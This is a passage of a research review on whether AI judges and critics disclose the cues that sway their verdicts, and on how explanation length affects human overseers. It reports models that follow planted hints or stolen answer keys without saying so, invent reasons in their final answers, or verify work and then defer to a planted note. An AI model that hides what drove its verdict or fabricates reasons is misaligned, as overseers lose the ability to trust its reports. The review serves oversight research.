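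Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that each pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another told the model that it had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation, and a third presented the answer as stolen from the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning presented the hint as something its answer depended on. By that standard, disclosure ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

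Young also scored the cases with a second method, which accepted any text containing a phrase from a list (such as "professor believes") and sent only the remaining texts to a panel of three model judges.

| Hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to phrase list and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 36% | 69% |
| An expert's opinion | 54% | 97% |
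| Answer in the question's metadata | 70% | 60% |
| Answer the automatic grader expects | 78% | 81% |
| Stolen answer key | 79% | 88% |

The expert's opinion is the hint most like the lead engineer's comment, and its disclosure rate is 54% or 97% depending on the scorer. A model can write "the professor believes B", offer other grounds for B, and choose B. The phrase list counts that as disclosure, but a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that clearer hints, a broader standard for disclosure and changes to the model may all have contributed. Disclosure rates are therefore hard to compare across studies, though differences within one study are more informative.

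Some failures to mention the hint may also have innocent explanations. Young compared one run without the hint to one run with it, so a model that changed its answer for some other reason would sometimes land on the hinted option and have no influence to disclose. A hint also doesn't have to act through a single step that the model could report. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that it might act as a subtle bias that builds up during the reasoning, or that it might act only early, through how the model frames the question, or only late, through how it weighs the evidence. Whichever of these is right, an overseer still needs to know that the verdict would have been different without the hint.

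### Judges that don't mention the label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran cue tests on models acting as judges. Six models compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of short creative texts from LitBench. The researchers added two labels after each pair, stating for instance that the first response was written in 2025 and the second in 1950, then swapped the labels and asked again. In other tests, they labelled the texts with the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education, or with whether the author was a person or a language model.

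The two reported figures are the verdict shift rate, which measures how far the labels moved the judge's choices, and the cue acknowledgment rate, which is the share of the judge's explanations that mention the label.

| Judge | Label | Dataset | Verdict shift | Explanations mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | ELI5 | 30% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Date | ELI5 | 37% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | ELI5 | 32% | 57% |
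| Qwen3-235B | Date | LitBench | 29% | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | LitBench | 71% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | LitBench | 74% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | ELI5 | −3% | 46% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B favoured the newer answer about equally on ELI5. Qwen3-235B's explanations often mentioned the date, which would have warned a reader about the bias, but GPT-4o's never did. On LitBench, Qwen3-235B favoured newer texts almost as strongly but hardly ever mentioned the date, so a critic that discloses a cue on one kind of work may not disclose it on another.

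The last row shows the opposite mismatch. Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity, but the label had little or no net effect on its choices. An overseer who took each mention as evidence that the label swayed the model would suspect a bias that the test didn't detect.

These models are old by now. Marioriyad and colleagues describe the verdict shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but their tables give a net difference, which is how much more often the judge chose the first response when it carried one label than when it carried the other. If, out of 100 verdicts, 35 followed the newer date and 5 followed the older one, the table would show 30% although 40 verdicts had changed. Small shifts may also be noise. Gender labels produced shifts between −6% and 4% with no consistent direction, so GPT-4o's 6% preference for "human" answers on ELI5 is weak evidence of a bias.

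The acknowledgment rate covers all of a judge's explanations, including those for verdicts that the label didn't move, so it isn't a disclosure rate in the sense above. When the acknowledgment rate is zero, the disclosure rate must be zero too. But we can't tell from Qwen3-235B's 57% how often the model mentioned the date when the date had moved its verdict.

The prompt also called for "a brief explanation", which may account for some of the failures to mention the date. A judge with space for only one or two reasons might give those about content and omit the date, even if it would have mentioned the date in a full page. Brevity can't be the only cause, since Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in more than half of its explanations under the same instruction. Repeating the test with a request for longer explanations would show how much brevity matters.

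### Judges that check and then defer

Those judges all worked from text alone. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label can still sway judges that have tools to check the work. Its four judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed its task. The researchers added a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident conclusion, which was always the opposite of the judge's own verdict without the note. They ran each version three times and took the majority verdict.

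The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, an agent had moved a database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived whether or not it saw the note. It passed the work without the note, but deferred to the expert and failed the work when the note was included. The researchers used a model judge to classify the harmful changes. In between two-thirds and three-quarters of those changes for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then sided with the note.

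If such a judge listed only its database queries and their results in its critique, every check it listed would be real, but the overseer wouldn't learn that the note had decided the verdict. Brown and colleagues measured how far the verdicts moved, but that doesn't show how often a judge would disclose the reason in a critique written for someone else.

Taking more turns to investigate didn't reliably make the judges less likely to defer to the note. The two Claude models deferred more often when they took more turns (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B deferred less often (−0.27 and −0.12). All four correlations are weak, and harder cases could have led the Claude models both to investigate longer and to defer more often.

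The verdicts depended on what the added text said, not just on its presence. In a related test with Sonnet 4.6, a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler of equal length. A note stating that a fault was present had far more effect than a request for the judge to check for it. Cue tests on critics need a control with filler of equal length, because any addition to a prompt can change a verdict.

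### Five label conditions and a lock on the evidence

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked whether labels change a judge's explanation as well as its verdict, and whether a different way of judging would help. Five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most tests the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. The labels attributed one to a language model and the other to older software that extracts sentences from the text. There were five conditions:

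- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: the labels designated as correct.
- Flip: the same labels, swapped.
- Placebo: a badge that looks credible but carries no information.
- Reveal-After: swapped labels first, and the correct ones after the judge has given its verdict.

Tapwal and colleagues call a judge cue-invariant if the labels change neither its verdicts nor its explanations. Let X be the texts, C the cues, r the judge's ranking, e its explanation, and φ some measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches the label. The two conditions are

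Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

Cue invariance differs from faithfulness. A judge that is swayed by a label and says so is faithful on that point but violates both conditions. A judge that is swayed but writes the same explanation as before violates only the first, so leaving out the label's influence would make its explanations look more stable. Tapwal and colleagues present cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. It is useful in practice because a judge that satisfies the first condition has no influence from that cue to disclose.

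They compared three ways of judging. In the plain version, the judge gave a verdict and two to four sentences of reasons. In the second, it had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third, Proof-Before-Preference, locks the evidence first:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the document or the summaries to support them, and gives no verdict.
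2. It may no longer change the notes. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. It adds up the scores, gives the verdict, and justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

In the work under review, the researchers tested the effect of length by padding one summary with fluent but redundant text. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Way of judging | Verdicts that moved towards the padded summary | Share of all movement that went that way | Explanations whose wording matched the cue |
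|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 to 11 points | 35% to 70% | 30% to 55% |
| Criterion by criterion | 9 to 14 points | 90% to 97% | 48% to 70% |
| Evidence locked first | 0 to 2 points | 0% to 18% | 15% to 26% |

The criterion-by-criterion judges were swayed most, even though conciseness was one of their criteria. The second column exaggerates this effect because it ignores how many verdicts changed in total. If only one verdict in a hundred changed, and it changed in favor of the padded summary, that column would show 100%. The first column gives the size of the effect, which was at most 14 points. The order of the judges was the same when the researchers rewrote one summary in a more confident tone.

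This experiment didn't test length, so it doesn't show that more reasoning makes a judge easier to sway. The criterion-by-criterion prompt also asked for only two to four sentences, so its explanations may not have been longer than the plain ones. The locked judge was swayed least, though it probably wrote the most, since it had to produce notes and quotations for every criterion. Collecting the evidence before stating a preference seems to have helped, perhaps along with the requirement to quote.

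Without labels, locked judges also declared ties for 82% to 94% of the near-identical pairs, while plain judges almost never did. A judge that usually declares a tie is hard to push towards either side, but that can't be the whole explanation for why locked judges were harder to sway. The criterion-by-criterion judges declared ties in 71% to 84% of cases and were still swayed most by padding. Because a tie was the right answer for these pairs, the result also doesn't show how well a locked judge would pick the better of two unequal summaries.

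The results for the labels themselves are harder to interpret. All of the plain judges' movement went towards the favoured summary with the "true" labels, but almost none did when the labels were swapped. If the judges had been following the labels, their verdicts should have moved that way both times. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds, so small differences between models may not mean much.

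Locking is also useful to an overseer because the quotations are easy to check against the texts, and the judge writes its notes before the verdict, so it can't compose them afterwards to fit. The judge could still have silently settled on a preference first and chosen quotations to support it. The printed prompt also keeps the summaries and their labels in view, so nothing except the instruction seems to stop the judge from using them when it scores.

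### Do longer texts disclose more?

Young also reports that in Anthropic's hint study, reasoning that concealed a hint was longer than reasoning that disclosed it. This counts against the idea that models leave things out to save space. It doesn't show that length causes concealment, because hard questions could lead to both. Arguing for a wrong answer may also take more words than disclosing a hint such as "the professor chose B".

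Young looked for the same pattern across the 12 open-weight models and found no consistent relationship. These are the three models with the longest reasoning and the three with the shortest:

| Model | Median reasoning tokens | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 3,818 | 57% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 3,290 | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,888 | 68% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 993 | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 951 | 85% |
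| MiniMax-M2.5 | 827 | 73% |

The long reasoners average 69% and the short ones 66%. But these are different models with different training, so the comparison can't show what would happen if one of them wrote more. The scoring may also have put long texts at a disadvantage. The model judges on the panel were given only the first 4,000 characters of the thinking text, roughly 1,000 tokens, and would have missed a hint mentioned later. Claude Sonnet 4 worked from the same prompt and may have had the same limit.

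In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) separately searched the thinking text and the answer that the user sees for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it.

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% | 4,832 |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% | 4,276 |
| Answer only | 0.5% | not given |
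| Neither | 11.8% | 4,348 |

Models mentioned the hint in their thinking text in 88% of cases and in their answer in 33%. A critic's critique corresponds to the answer, so an overseer who reads only the critique could miss most of the model's disclosures. The gap varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B repeated most of its mentions in the answer.

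Longer thinking did little to close this gap. Reasoning length had a rank correlation of only 0.064 with whether the hint reached the answer, and Young found no significant difference when comparing typical lengths within each model. These results cover only what passes from the thinking text to the answer, not whether length helps disclosure in general.

The word search is also crude. It counted "source" as a reference to the metadata hint and "evaluation" as a reference to the grader, but both words could easily appear by chance in several thousand tokens of thinking and are less likely to do so in a short answer. The true gap could therefore be smaller than 55 points, although paraphrases that the search missed could change it in either direction.

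Many of the answers that disclosed nothing were too short to disclose anything. In the models with the largest gaps, the most common pattern was a single-letter answer. Step-3.5-Flash, for example, worked out that option A was correct because the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left. It then noted that the answer key listed C, chose to follow it, and replied "C". A longer answer might have included the reason for that choice.

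A longer answer might also have included a false reason. DeepSeek-R1 followed a hint to the wrong answer on a question about urinary catheters in diabetic patients. In its thinking text, the model had supported a different option on the grounds that high blood sugar helps bacteria grow. In its answer, it argued that these patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on a catheter. That argument appeared nowhere in the thinking text. The answer would have looked much better supported to a reader than a bare letter, but it would have misled them about why the model chose it.

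### A larger thinking budget

The studies described so far planted cues. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) instead looked for undisclosed influences in ordinary questions. They gave 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning from their hemispheres. It also answered no to the reverse question, this time reasoning that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other.

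The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model got one version right much more often than the other and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that kind of question. Rates ranged from 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to almost zero. They acknowledge that the change of wording might instead lead the model to recall different facts, but some of their evidence points to rationalisation. For instance, probes could partly detect the leaning in a model's activations before it had written any reasoning.

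Across all the models, the length of the reasoning had practically no correlation with unfaithfulness (0.009). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested with different amounts of thinking. Without extended thinking, 1.84% of its pairs were unfaithful. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, the rate fell to 0.04% (2 of 4,834 pairs), and with 64,000 tokens it was slightly higher than that.

The researchers found questions that the model had declined to answer on the small budget because it lacked the information. On the large budget, it invented reasons for a yes or a no. A critic with a large budget could do the same with a library it didn't recognise, and reason its way to "correct" when it should have written "I can't tell". These were a handful of cases in one model from 2025, so they illustrate the risk but don't establish how common it is. Letting the model think at all helped much more than giving it a larger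 budget.

### Mentioning everything

Even if longer critiques disclosed more cues, that alone wouldn't make them more informative. A critic could reach a disclosure rate of 100% by repeating every code comment, every label and every line of the specification, but the overseer still wouldn't know which item had moved the verdict.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with 75 models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, recorded whether the model's answer changed, and checked whether its explanation contained the inserted word. In one case, a model read about a teacher warning her students in a museum and had to judge whether this fitted the statement that she was trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. It answered "neutral". When "enjoy" was changed to "exultantly enjoy", the model switched to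 "contradiction", and its explanation used the word "exultantly". In another case, calling a building "greyish" changed the model's answer about whether a man was outdoors, but the explanation didn't mention the colour.

An older version of this test scored only the share of influential words that appeared in the explanation, so a model that copied out the whole question would get a perfect score. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count false mentions, which are inserted words that the explanation includes even though they didn't change the answer.

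In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher plants one irrelevant comment in each of 100 functions, and 10 of the comments change a critic's verdict. The critic writes short critiques, long critiques, or critiques that repeat every comment.

| | Short | Long | Repeats everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions among the 10 comments that mattered | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Mentions among the 90 that didn't | 9 | 45 | 90 |
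| Disclosure rate | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Chance that a mentioned comment mattered | 36% | 17% | 10% |
| Chance that an unmentioned comment mattered | 6% | 2% | – |

Before reading a critique, the overseer knows that a comment has a 10% chance of having mattered. Critiques that repeat every comment leave that chance at 10%, so their perfect disclosure rate doesn't help the overseer identify which comments mattered. A mention in a short critique gives the overseer a good reason to investigate a comment, while long critiques are more useful for ruling out the comments they omit. Which is more useful overall depends on whether the overseer has time to follow up 54 mentions or only 14.

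A single score for faithfulness has to weigh these against each other. One option is the correlation between mentioning a cue and being moved by it. If H is the share of influential cues that the explanation mentions, F the share of uninfluential cues that it mentions, and k the number of influential cues divided by the number of uninfluential ones, the correlation is

√k (H − F) / √[(kH + F)(k(1 − H) + 1 − F)]

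In the example k is 10/90, and the correlation is 0.35 for the short critiques and 0.24 for the long ones. It can't be calculated for the critic that repeats everything, because that critic's mentions never vary. The short critiques appear more faithful only because few of the planted comments changed the verdict, which left many more chances for false mentions. If half of the comments had changed the verdict, with the same H and F, both kinds of critique would have scored 0.44.

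Siegel and colleagues found this effect in real explanations. They told models to write explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", making theirs one of the few studies to set explanation length directly. Qwen2.5-72B scored higher on correlation when its explanations were concise. On one dataset, however, only 1.4% of the inserted words had changed its answer, so a model that mentioned many of them was bound to score badly. The result is therefore weak evidence that short explanations are more faithful.

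Their alternative, F-AUROC, plots H against F for each length instruction and measures the area under the outline of the points. A model scores 0.5 if its mentions carry no information at any length, and 1 if it can mention every influential word and no others. The critic in the invented example would score 0.78 for its short and long critiques combined. If writing more only moves the critic along the same curve, the overseer gets more hits but also more false mentions. To be more faithful at a given level of detail, the critic has to get better at telling which factors moved its verdict.

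Larger models scored better on this measure within each family, and more accurate models scored better overall. That is encouraging, but the tasks were common-sense questions, where Siegel and colleagues point out that an accurate model faces little conflict between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. A critic swayed by the lead engineer's comment does face that conflict, because "I traced the input" sounds like a better reason than "someone senior approved it".

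The scoring counts any mention of the inserted word as disclosure, so a critique that said "the comment from the lead engineer is irrelevant" would pass even if the comment had decided the verdict. Because the method changes one word at a time, it can also miss a factor that duplicates another, just as deleting one check at a time can. A critic trained to maximise any of these scores could learn to mention the kinds of cue that experimenters tend to plant.

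A direct test for critics would combine the two designs. The experimenter would plant comments in many functions, let the critic reach its verdicts, and then ask it to critique each function once in a sentence, once in a paragraph and once in two pages. The verdicts would already be fixed, so only the critiques would vary. If the two-page critiques named more of the comments that had moved the verdict, but no more of those that hadn't, the extra length would have made them more faithful.

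## How length affects human overseers

A longer critique can change how much people trust it, whether or not it discloses more of what influenced the verdict. The most direct test comes from scientific peer review, where experts critique papers and other experts judge those critiques.

### Padded peer reviews

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment they ran at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They took one review of each of ten papers and wrote a second version that was longer but no better. They turned the review form's headings into introductory sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers in words, and copied in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

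The 458 evaluators were reviewers and meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewers) from the same conference, but none had seen the original reviews of these papers. Each received one paper with either the short or the padded version of its review, chosen at random. They rated the review's overall quality from 1 to 7 and their agreement with four statements about it from 1 to 5.

| What evaluators rated | Average increase with padding |
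|---|---|
| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 0.56 |
| Covers all the required aspects (5-point scale) | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback (5-point scale) | 0.37 |
| Supports its evaluations well (5-point scale) | 0.31 |
| Shows an adequate understanding of the paper (5-point scale) | 0.25 |

The average overall score rose from 3.73 to 4.29 with padding. If we randomly picked one evaluator for each version of the same review, the padded version would get the higher score 64% of the time, counting ties as half. If length had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

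Padding raised the coverage rating most, although it covered nothing new. Evaluators may have judged coverage partly by how full each section looked. The padded reviews also seemed better supported, even though the padding contained no new evidence. A critic could pad its critique of the averaging function in the same way, by adding headings, restating the specification and repeating its verdict. The critique would still contain four stated checks, but the overseer might think the critic had been more thorough.

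The increase was 0.39 points for meta-reviewers and 0.58 for ordinary reviewers, but there were only 124 meta-reviewers and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so it is unclear whether senior reviewers were less affected.

Humans wrote these reviews, and the evaluators rated the reviews' quality, not whether their verdicts on the papers were right. The experiment therefore doesn't show that padding would lead anyone to accept a wrong verdict. The evaluators were volunteers, and nothing depended on their ratings. They had the paper but hadn't reviewed it themselves, so they may have relied more on appearances than someone who knew it well would. Many overseers of AI critics are in a similar position, since they use a critic to avoid reviewing everything themselves.

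Another result from the same conference suggests that the verdict can matter more to a reader than length. Goldberg and colleagues compared authors' ratings of favourable and unfavourable reviews of their own papers, using 418 matched pairs of reviews that were similar in length and that other people had rated about equally good. Authors scored the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average, more than twice the effect of padding. Programmers may likewise be easily persuaded by a critic that approves of their own code.

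### More confidence, no better judgement

The other controlled experiments in this section used explanations in which a model argues for an answer to a question, rather than critiques of existing work. They are still relevant because readers make a similar decision about whether to accept a model's conclusion after reading its reasons. But an overseer can check a critique against the work it describes, whereas these participants usually had only the question and their own knowledge.

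*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) varied the length of explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each of 179 participants saw a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 words for the short ones. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

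Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with nine-word statements, and most confident when the explanations were long. But they didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an average AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word statements, where guessing gives 0.5. This is similar to the invented example, in which the overseer accepts more verdicts without telling them apart any better.

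The design partly explains why both figures are so low. Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording of the explanations as well as their length, so an explanation might include "I am sure" even when the model's confidence in the answer was low. In a separate experiment with ordinary explanations, participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored higher, at 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had useful information that their explanations didn't convey.

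The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's probability, with "not sure" for low values and "sure" for high ones. In those cases, participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations. An accurate statement of the critic's confidence could help an overseer more than another paragraph of reasons.

People and models may react differently to length. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), longer records of checking made models acting as overseers reject more correct work.

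### A possible middle length

A middle length might work best if very short explanations give readers too little to examine and very long ones tire or impress them. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports some support for this. The researchers showed 24 professionals GPT-5's responses to 15 critical-thinking problems. Each response contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven responses, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis intact. The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length.

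| Length of response | Right responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% | −4 points |
| Medium | 81% | 46% | 35 points |
| Long | 80% | 69% | 10 points |

Participants caught 54% of the errors in medium-length responses, but only 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. With short responses they were slightly more likely to accept a wrong response than a right one.

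The evidence for these differences is weak. The three groups had only seven wrong responses in total, an average of just over two each, and the researchers didn't write the same response at three lengths, so one unusually obvious error among the medium responses could have produced much of their advantage. The 95% intervals for catching errors overlap, at 13% to 42% for short responses, 36% to 71% for medium and 17% to 49% for long. Even a real peak in this range would be little help in deciding whether an overseer should prefer a one-page critique to a five-page one, because 150 words is short for a critique.

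Participants mostly accepted a conclusion that didn't follow from the analysis directly above it, which may be the more striking result. Some did notice, and one wrote that the breakdown seemed fine until "a switch at the end". An overseer might similarly approve a function because the critique ends with "correct", even if one of its paragraphs describes a failure.

### Thinking text, summaries and two-sided explanations

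Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of text that a user might see next to an answer. The 125 participants, all high-school graduates, judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers chose problems so that participants could follow the reasoning but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves.

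There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer, and the second also saw R1's full thinking text. The third saw a summary of that text in under 250 words. The fourth saw an explanation of up to 250 words in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, argued that the answer was right. The fifth saw V3's reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong, with up to 250 words for each side.

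| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 47% |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 16 points | 44% |
| Summary of thinking text | 66% | 51% | 15 points | 44% |
| Full thinking text | 75% | 54% | 21 points | 42% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 41% |

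In the paper's figures, every kind of text widened the gap between right and wrong answers, and the full thinking text widened it as much as the two-sided explanation did. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that thinking text and one-sided explanations are persuasive without being informative, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

These two groups differed in how readily they said yes. In signal detection terms, discrimination (d′) was 0.57 with the thinking text and 0.54 with the two-sided explanation, while the response criterion (c) was −0.39 and −0.19. People who saw both sides were more cautious about accepting any answer. That caution is useful when accepting bad work does more harm than rejecting good work, as it would for code that controls a medical device.

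All of these comparisons are uncertain because each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements and has a standard error of about five points. Even the increase in the gap from 6 points to 21 could be due to chance.

Comparing the full thinking text with its summary comes closest to testing the effect of length, because the summary condenses the same reasoning. Readers of the full text accepted more right answers and slightly more wrong ones, and the gap between these two acceptance rates was six points wider than for readers of the summary. There is therefore no sign in the study that the longer text worsened people's judgement, but the difference is too small to show that it helped.

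One example shows how a two-sided explanation can make people cautious without giving them evidence. R1 had solved an integral correctly. V3 argued against the answer by saying that someone might have misapplied a symmetry rule or got −1 instead of 1 in one step, but it didn't find any such mistake in the answer. A two-sided critique of the averaging function might similarly warn that the function would fail on an empty list if the programmer had forgotten to handle that case. An overseer who checked would find that the programmer had handled it. The warning is therefore a useful prompt to check, but not a reason to doubt the verdict.

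The explanations also weren't accounts of how R1 had reached its answer, because V3, a different model, wrote them afterwards. Yet when Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, 83% of responses about the one-sided explanations were yes, compared with 57% for R1's actual thinking text. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against testing faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is.

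Participants judged answers less accurately when they said the thinking text had helped. In those cases, they judged 56% of the answers correctly and accepted 87%, compared with 67% and 36% when they said it hadn't helped. They rated the text after deciding about the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

### Measuring whether reasons expose errors

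Raw accuracy is a poor measure of how much an explanation helps, since a reader may be able to judge the answer without it. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called error verifiability, which accounts for this. It measures how well a justification enables a reader to tell whether an answer is correct.

The measure compares a judgement made from the answer alone with one made from the answer and its justification. Let G be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let c₀ be 1 if the judgement from the answer alone is correct, and cⱼ be 1 if the judgement with the justification is correct. G and c₀ define four cases:

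- **False positive (FP):** the answer is wrong, but the reader would accept it without a justification. A good justification exposes the error.
- **True negative (TN):** the answer is wrong, and the reader would reject it. The justification shouldn't talk them out of this.
- **False negative (FN):** the answer is right, but the reader would reject it. The justification should change their mind.
- **True positive (TP):** the answer is right, and the reader would accept it. The justification shouldn't put them off.

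The score for each case is the average of cⱼ, or how often readers judge correctly once they have the justification. For example, v_FP = E[cⱼ | G = 0, c₀ = 0]. Error verifiability is the plain average of the four:

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

A reader who accepts everything scores 0 in the first two cases and 1 in the other two, for an average of 0.5. Because the cases have equal weight, this average stays the same even if the model is usually right.

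For a critic, the answer is the verdict and the justification is the critique. Suppose the averaging function is missing the lines that handle an empty list, and the critic wrongly approves it. An overseer who would accept the verdict without the critique is in the first case. The critique succeeds if it leads them to reject the verdict, perhaps because it lists the inputs the critic tried and an empty list isn't among them. The measure doesn't test whether the list describes what the critic really did.

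Zhu and colleagues used it to examine preference training, in which a model learns to produce the kind of response that raters preferred in a comparison. These are their results for Tulu3.1-8B, a small open model, on school maths problems:

| Case | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| FP: wrong answer, accepted without a justification | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| TN: wrong answer, rejected without a justification | 0.872 | 0.824 |
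| FN: right answer, rejected without a justification | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| TP: right answer, accepted without a justification | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| v_bal | 0.854 | 0.823 |

The first total is (0.717 + 0.872 + 0.872 + 0.955) / 4 = 0.854. After preference training, the raters recognised more of the right answers but caught fewer of the wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues tested two model families on four sets of questions. In all eight comparisons, the average of the two wrong-answer scores fell after preference training. But v_bal rose in six of them because gains on right answers outweighed losses on wrong ones. An overseer who mainly wants to catch mistakes should therefore look at the four scores separately.

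The researchers suggest that preference training makes every response more fluent and so hides cues that used to reveal errors. Tulu's accuracy on these problems also rose from 66% to 82%, so the remaining mistakes may have been harder to spot however the model explained them.

The raters in these comparisons were three small commercial models, so the results don't directly show that people became worse at catching errors. To check whether the models were a reasonable substitute for people, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 university students to judge answers to competition maths problems without scratch paper or calculators. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The difference is about four judgements in 150, so the justifications may have had no effect. The students had passed a screening test, and many could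 probably check the answers themselves. They agreed moderately with the model raters, with a kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Adding information from outside

Zhu and colleagues also tried to improve justifications by rewriting them with numbered steps, more formal language or simpler language, but the results were inconsistent. The simpler versions cut repetition but were supposed to keep every step. On school maths, they lowered v_bal by 0.06 to 0.08 for all three models tested. Picking the longest or shortest of five responses didn't reliably help either. If these raters are a guide, shortening a critique won't necessarily make its errors easier to see.

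Two other methods did help, both by adding information. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares a response with several alternative responses to the same question and rewrites the justification to point out where they disagree. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 on maths problems, but it didn't work consistently on factual questions. In oracle-rephrase, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) checks each claim in the justification, and the rewritten version marks the claims that the stronger model found wrong or couldn't verify. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual questions.

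Neither method reveals more about how the original model reached its answer. The extra text helps because another model, or another attempt at the problem, supplies evidence. The output of a separate testing program could help an overseer of code in the same way, even if it didn't change how faithful the critique was.

Evidence from outside the explanation also helped people. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with access to responses from a fictional AI system. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones, though by less than explanations did.

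Explanations could also reveal errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and participants relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none at all. A longer critique has more room for such contradictions. This is an argument for longer critiques only if the overseer reads closely enough to notice the contradictions, and it rests on only three explanations.

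### What programmers do with long comments

Studies of actual AI critiques in real software projects suggest that programmers are less likely to act on longer ones. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 22,000 comments by 16 automatic review tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Concise comments and comments that contained code were more likely to lead to a change. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,791 comments by newer tools, mostly Copilot, Cursor and Codex. They also found that programmers were less likely to act on long and complex comments. The strongest predictor of action was whether a comment suggested replacement code.

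This need not conflict with the peer-review experiment, in which padding improved people's opinion of a review, because acting on a comment takes more work than giving a review a higher score. A programmer might be impressed by a long comment and still put off acting on it.

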